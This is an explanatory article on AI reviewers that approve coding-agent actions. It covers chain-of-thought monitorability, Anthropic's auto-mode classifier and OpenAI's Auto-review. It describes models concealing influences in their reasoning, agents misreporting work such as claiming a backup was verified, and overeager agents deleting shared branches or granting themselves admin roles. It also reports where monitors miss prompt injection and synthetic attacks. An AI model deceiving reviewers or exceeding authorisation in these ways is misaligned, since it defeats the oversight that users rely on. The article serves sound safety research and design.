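*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways a model's reasoning can be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't reflect the computation behind the answer. The model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification. It may need to write something to compute the answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words.

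*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) found that when a model was explicitly told to change its behaviour, the instruction tended to appear in its reasoning, where a monitor could spot it. When the same influence was implicit, the model's behaviour still shifted, but detection fell by 41 to 46 percentage points in two of four settings and by 11 in a third. A chain of thought that shows no improper influence is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

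### Private reasoning is not a rationale

A proposer's private reasoning can differ from its message to the reviewer. For example, it might write "the log only shows that the backup started, but it's probably fine" in its reasoning and "I have verified the backup" in its message. Experiments that show a reviewer "the reasoning" may show either text, and results for one don't carry over to the other.

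*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured how much the private reasoning and final answers of open-weight models differed after the models received misleading hints. Someone who read only the final answer would miss 55.4% of the cases where the private reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, and over 90% for two of the models. In only 0.5% of cases did the acknowledgement appear in the answer but not the reasoning. In 11.8% of the influenced cases, neither text mentioned the hint. The paper suggests treating any difference between the two texts as a warning sign.

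Incentives help to explain the gap. A model writes private reasoning to reach an answer, and admitting a doubt there may help it avoid a mistake. It writes a rationale to get its plan approved, and admitting the same doubt there can lead the reviewer to reject the plan. In Saunders's example, an agent scores higher by leaving a problem out. Rewarding a model for approvals can teach it to do this, even if nobody trains it to lie.

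Private reasoning loses its protection if it affects the reward. According to Davies and Bearman, training that penalises certain content in the chain of thought pushes models to hide bad intentions instead of changing their behaviour. If a reviewer reads the reasoning and a developer then trains the proposer on the reviewer's verdicts, the reasoning becomes a second rationale, shaped by what reviewers approve. A developer who wants the reasoning to stay informative should keep those verdicts out of training.

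Showing the reviewer all of the private reasoning is still risky. *Gaming the Judge* found that invented progress in an agent's reasoning fooled judges, although most of them recognised fewer successes when the original reasoning was removed. A designer could have a separate model compare the private reasoning with the rationale and pass on only the discrepancies. In the deletion example, the reviewer would read "the proposer's notes record only that the backup started" and know to run a restore.

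### Letting the reviewer look around

Software reviewers often see only the diff, the list of lines that a change adds or removes. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw the diff alone. The comparison added repository access and code execution together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

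Giving an AI reviewer more context can make its reviews worse. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) gave AI reviewers a diff with a summary, then added information about how the code runs, and then outlines of the tests. Performance fell at each step, although the largest package was only 500 tokens (word fragments) longer than the smallest, so length alone is unlikely to explain the decline. The paper attributes it to how models attend to the material, because selecting the material better had not solved the problem.

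*AACR-Bench* (2026) found a different fault in one set of failures. A search program had picked extracts from the repository in advance, and they were often irrelevant to the problem. The reviewer then reliably caught only errors visible in the diff, such as misspellings and breaches of code style. According to the paper, reviewers that look things up when they need them have an advantage here.

A reviewer that does its own searching can still miss details. Scientists in Kim and colleagues' study left 28 comments praising AI reviewers for opening a paper's source code, which one scientist admitted rarely doing. They also left 37 comments noting that AI reviewers had called something missing when the paper contained it. Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to the limited amount of text a model can hold at once. When a model reaches that limit, it summarises what it has read and loses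 details.

### The proposer's record as a list of leads

*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the choice between blind and informed review. All reviewers could read the repository, and some also received the coding agent's trajectory, the record of its messages, commands, failed attempts and test results. Three set-ups of coding agents produced 339 solutions to 113 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed them through two tools, giving six combinations of agent set-up and review tool.

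To decide what the reviewers ought to find, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol compare each solution with a reference solution that the reviewers never saw. This produced 882 comments. They tested the method with an earlier model on 100 real code changes, where it recovered about 81% of the comments human reviewers had made.

| What the reviewer had besides the diff and repository | Share of the reference comments found |
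|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% |
| The full trajectory | 25.9% |
| A selection of messages | 29.0% |
| A map linking points in the trajectory to evidence | 30.4% |

The full trajectory helped in only four of the six combinations. Luo and colleagues tried four other ways of presenting or using it, two of which are in the last two rows of the table. On average, all four worked better than giving the reviewer only the diff and repository. The map did best, but the messages came close and used fewer tokens.

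These gains are evidence for showing reviewers some of how the work was done, and they would be surprising if conformity had risen a lot. But the study measured only recall, time and cost, so some of the extra comments may be false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol was both the reviewer and the source of the reference comments, so the results may favour the faults that model tends to find. The agents were also recording their work rather than arguing for approval.

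One case shows how a false statement can help a reviewer. The task was to extend cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects and lets developers register their own conversion functions. The agent wrote that its new method would still respect those functions. The reviewer tested this by registering a function that always returned 999 and running the new method, which returned 1. The agent's claim was wrong, but without it the reviewer might not have thought to run that test.

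### Supplied and gathered context

In both the cattrs case and OpenAI's code review, the reviewer collected the decisive evidence. A reviewer needs to know who selected a piece of evidence as well as where it came from. For the disk-space plan, one party can produce the evidence and another can select it.

| What the reviewer reads | Who produced it | Who selected it |
|---|---|---|
| "I have verified the backup" | The proposer | The proposer |
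| A backup log pasted into the proposal | The backup software | The proposer |
| A backup log the reviewer opened | The backup software | The reviewer |
| The result of a restore the reviewer ran | The restore software | The reviewer |

A genuine log can still mislead a reviewer if the proposer pasted in last week's log or left out the line reporting an error. Such selection can mislead even when the proposer doesn't intend to deceive, as with Cuadron and Gupta's agents, which relied mostly on their own tests. Technical detail can also make supplied context look sounder than it is. Of 13 mistaken criticisms that Kim and colleagues' meta-reviewer accepted, ten came from AI reviewers, and the researchers think it accepted those ten because they were technically specific.

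Gathering evidence doesn't make a reviewer fully independent, because the proposer may already have changed what the reviewer inspects. For example, if the agent renamed a table an hour ago, a search for that table will return something different. The designer can give the reviewer a snapshot of the server from before the agent started, along with a record of every change since. The reviewer should have read-only access and run any test restores on a spare machine, because the check itself could otherwise cause an accident.

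The extra work needn't be large. Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewer using a small fraction of the computing needed to write the code still caught a large share of the known serious problems. More computing mostly reduced false alarms. But with less computing, performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code, so reviewers of AI plans may need more.

A reviewer that relies only on its own searches may not know where to look. If the billing job that reads the old table runs on a different server, a reviewer could inspect the database thoroughly, miss the job, and approve the deletion. If the rationale includes "I checked the billing server and nothing there reads this table", the reviewer learns that the billing server exists. It should then search that server itself or, if it has no access, treat the sentence as an unverified claim and ask the requester.

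## Two deployed AI approvers that see different things

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are AI agents that write and run software on a programmer's computer. Both can stop to ask the programmer's permission before a risky step, and in 2026 each company added a second model that can answer in the programmer's place. Anthropic's reviewer is blind to what the agent says about its own work, while OpenAI's reviewer sees it.

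Anthropic and OpenAI were both worried that people had stopped paying attention to approval requests. Claude Code users approve 93% of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. In OpenAI's internal traffic, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) found that a sizable minority of users let Codex run any command beginning with the word "python", which permits almost anything.

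### Which actions reach the reviewer

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in its project without review, because the programmer can inspect the edits afterwards. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that decides only whether to allow or block them.

Codex relies more on a sandbox, an enforced limit on the files and network connections the agent can use. The agent works freely inside it, and Auto-review handles only requests to go outside. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

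Both companies let the agent carry on after a refusal, but only up to a set number of refusals. Claude Code goes back to asking the programmer after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts the agent after three in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews.

Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default for individual and team subscribers in August. New terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*). In Codex, the programmer is still the default reviewer, and OpenAI offers Auto-review as a setting.

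### What each reviewer sees

The first column of answers below comes from Anthropic's guide and the second from OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for that feature.

| Item | Auto mode's classifier | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | Yes | Yes |
| The action awaiting approval | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's earlier actions | Yes, except lookups such as file reads and searches | Yes, the relevant ones |
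| What those actions returned (tool results) | No | Yes, the relevant ones |
| The agent's visible messages | No | Yes |
| The agent's private chain of thought | No | No |
| Facts gathered for the review | Some, which Claude Code collects itself | Some, if the reviewer makes its own read-only checks, which it rarely does |

The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project. Anthropic removes the short description the agent attaches to each command, which is one place a proposer can put an assurance into the plan itself. Anthropic's guide gives this list of what the classifier sees for reviews that Claude Code requests directly. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, Anthropic moved the classifier to its own servers by default on 19 September 2026, so the list may not exactly describe reviews run there.

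In the disk-space example, Anthropic's classifier would see the request for more space and the command that deletes the table, but not "I have verified the backup" or the backup log. By default it blocks the deletion of stored data that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name, so it would probably block the command. If the backup is sound, that would be a false alarm, which the user could resolve by naming the table.

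If the same command had to run outside the sandbox, Auto-review would see the assurance and could also see the log, so it could approve a safe deletion without interrupting anyone. But the assurance might also sway it.

Showing the reviewer the requester's own words is also more complicated when an agent passes part of its work to a second agent. The second agent receives its instructions where a user's messages would appear, so everything it does could look as if the user authorised it. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task when the first agent hands it over, while the record still shows that the agent chose it. The classifier checks the second agent's work again when it finishes.

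### The companies' reasons

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the classifier should "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said". Anthropic's engineers worried that the agent could give a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier.

They had mostly honest agents in mind. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of a project. In another, an agent tried to migrate a production database. These agents were overeager, meaning they were trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. An overeager agent's reasons are sincere and its action looks like sensible problem-solving, so a reviewer who reads the reasons would find no sign of bad intent.

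Anthropic removes tool results for a different reason, to protect the classifier from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file in the hope that an agent will follow them. A classifier that never reads the page can't be influenced by it, and usually doesn't need to read it. If the agent tries to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier can see that the user never asked for that. The agent still reads the page, so a separate program scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

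OpenAI's reasons are mostly about separating the agent from its reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat a request for approval as another obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run, and its rules are easier to test and improve.

They say less about why the reviewer should read the agent's messages. The reviewer has to weigh the user's intentions, the environment and the likely effects of the action, and tool results can help with the last two. OpenAI also lets the reviewer approve a high-risk action that the user has sufficiently authorised, so the recent conversation matters. But the user's own messages could establish that permission without the agent's commentary.

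### Anthropic's comparison of the alternatives

Anthropic chose to show the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions after testing it with more and less information. When the classifier also saw the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a set of overeager actions. Anthropic's engineers suspect that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the verdict. When the classifier saw only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

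This is the most direct evidence from a product in use that a reviewer can do better without the proposer's account, but it is thin. Anthropic gives no figures for the rejected versions. It also added the agent's messages and the tool results together, so the drop could have come from either one or from the extra length. Testing all four combinations of including or omitting each kind of material would separate the effects. The version with tool results but not the agent's messages would be especially informative, because the reviewer would see the backup log but not the assurance.

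The other result is easier to explain, because a command alone doesn't show whether anyone asked for it. In a case from Anthropic's own work, a user asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Anthropic's classifier detected the mismatch just by comparing the request with the command.

### What the classifier misses

The classifier first gives a quick verdict on every action that reaches it, under instructions to block if in doubt. If the verdict is to block, it looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages in March, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

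| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate, 10,000 real actions by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

On the overeager actions, J is almost the same for both arrangements (0.85 and 0.83), but it is a poor basis for choosing between them because dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, then out of 100,000 actions the first stage alone would stop about 93 of the 100 overeager ones and block about 8,500 harmless ones. The two stages together would stop 83 and block about 400. Stopping the other ten would therefore mean about 8,100 more interruptions, and people facing that many would probably switch the system off.

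The 17% is about nine of the 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 8% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set can't include overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and to compare options for what the classifier sees, which could make the results better than they would be on new cases.

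In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to the code, and the classifier took this to cover a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. The equivalent in the disk-space example would be treating "free some disk space" as permission to delete a table. Hiding the agent's arguments doesn't prevent this error, because the classifier makes it when interpreting the user's own words.

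According to Anthropic's current documentation, a user who wants a risky action has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. The approval normally covers one action. Some blocks, such as the one on sending secrets to outside services, stay in place even if the user consents.

Anthropic also admits that the classifier can't trace where the agent's information came from. In its example, the agent acts on a computing job called "abc123" that the user never mentioned, and the classifier has no way to distinguish a name the agent found in a query from one it made up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for protection against prompt injection. The classifier would have the same problem if the agent had found the old table's name in the migration script, because it would see that the agent ran the script but not what the script printed.

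The classifier also can't take into account the evidence that the agent gathers. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, it reads the agent's commands but not their output, so a user may have to state a fact that the agent has already looked up. An agent that restored a sample of the backup and checked it would look no more careful to the classifier than one that ran the restore and ignored an error.

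### Facts from the software

In August 2026 Anthropic announced a partial remedy that gives the classifier more facts about the environment without showing it the agent's account of them. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code itself now checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. It also passes on whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted. Users can list the servers and storage they trust, and an organisation can have its own program attach a note to the result of an action.

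A good rationale would contain facts like these, but the proposer neither writes nor selects them, so they fit neither blind nor informed review as people usually describe them. For the disk-space plan, a company could write a program that reports when the table was last read and when someone last restored its backup successfully.

Anthropic made the main changes after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic and withheld another set. After the changes, the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. On the withheld attacks, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

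The result on unseen attacks is more convincing, because Anthropic could have fitted its changes to the attacks it already had. It suggests that the right extra facts help a reviewer, whereas the agent's messages and raw tool results had made it worse. However, Anthropic also gave the classifier more explicit rules about handling data, so the new facts may not explain all of the improvement. Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for the change, so some of the improvement could come from the classifier being stricter overall. The attacks were also more malicious than anything Anthropic expects the agent to do unprompted, so the 7% figure doesn't estimate how often the classifier fails in ordinary use.

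### Auto mode compared with people

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
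|---|---|---|---|
| The tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's block rate stayed the same. Testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so asking them about those commands would have added little.

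The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so programmers protecting a real database might be more careful. The study reports no false-alarm rate for either side, and it didn't vary whether the testers saw the agent's reasons. It supports replacing an inattentive person with a model, but it doesn't show what the model should see. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every request carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

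A comparison of real sessions points the same way but is harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Programmers chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and the safety systems may have flagged the two modes at different rates.

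Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its single permission requests. Anthropic sees this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely. Users may also have more reason to reject a plan, since most single commands are harmless, and rejecting a plan can simply mean choosing the option to keep planning and telling the agent what to change. The gap still suggests a sensible division of labour, in which the programmer judges the plan and a model checks the commands that carry it out.

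### Auto-review's figures and limits

OpenAI tested its reviewer in the spring of 2026, using GPT-5.4 Thinking. The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox in a sample of internal work from March. Including actions that never needed review, 99.93% of all actions went ahead. Trębacz and colleagues compared the reviewer's verdicts with requests that users had approved, so its refusals include false alarms and perhaps some bad actions that users had wrongly approved.

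Trębacz and colleagues mostly measured detection on synthetic cases because real work contains few dangerous actions. The reviewer refused 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% of the prompt-injection attacks that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure drops to 90.2% when attacks that delete or tamper with data, which are closest to the disk-space example, are included. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. On a test called MonitoringBench, the reviewer refused at least one action in 96.1% of the hard cases.

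They also found cases in which testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they warn users not to treat Auto-review as a security guarantee. They don't offer it as protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because the reviewer judges only the requests that reach it. For that they recommend other methods, including monitoring the private chain of thought. Anthropic also sees such monitoring as complementing its classifier, since each can catch things the other misses.

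### Why the figures cannot rank the two systems

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Other attacks missed | 5.7% of synthetic data leaks | 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections, in three categories |
| Ordinary actions refused | 0.4% of actions by employees | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox, or 0.07% of all actions |

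Either system can rank first in the last row, depending on the OpenAI figure used. Auto-review looks better in the rows on misses, but nobody has run both systems on the same cases, and synthetic cases may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones. Each company also built the tests for its own product and decided what counted as dangerous.

The figures are also for older reviewer models. Anthropic's guide now lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default classifier. According to its release notes, OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from Codex on 31 August 2026 for people who sign in with ChatGPT, so a different model may now review their requests.

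Anthropic commissioned one test of both products from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against several agents, using July 2026 versions of the software. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, 42 attempts (5.83%) succeeded.

Most of that gap comes from the agents, not the reviewers. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol without a reviewer, and Auto-review appears to have prevented about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test therefore shows more about Auto-review's contribution than auto mode's, and it can't show whether either reviewer would do better if it saw what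 the other sees. Trajectory Labs also didn't test the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review the week before Anthropic published the results.
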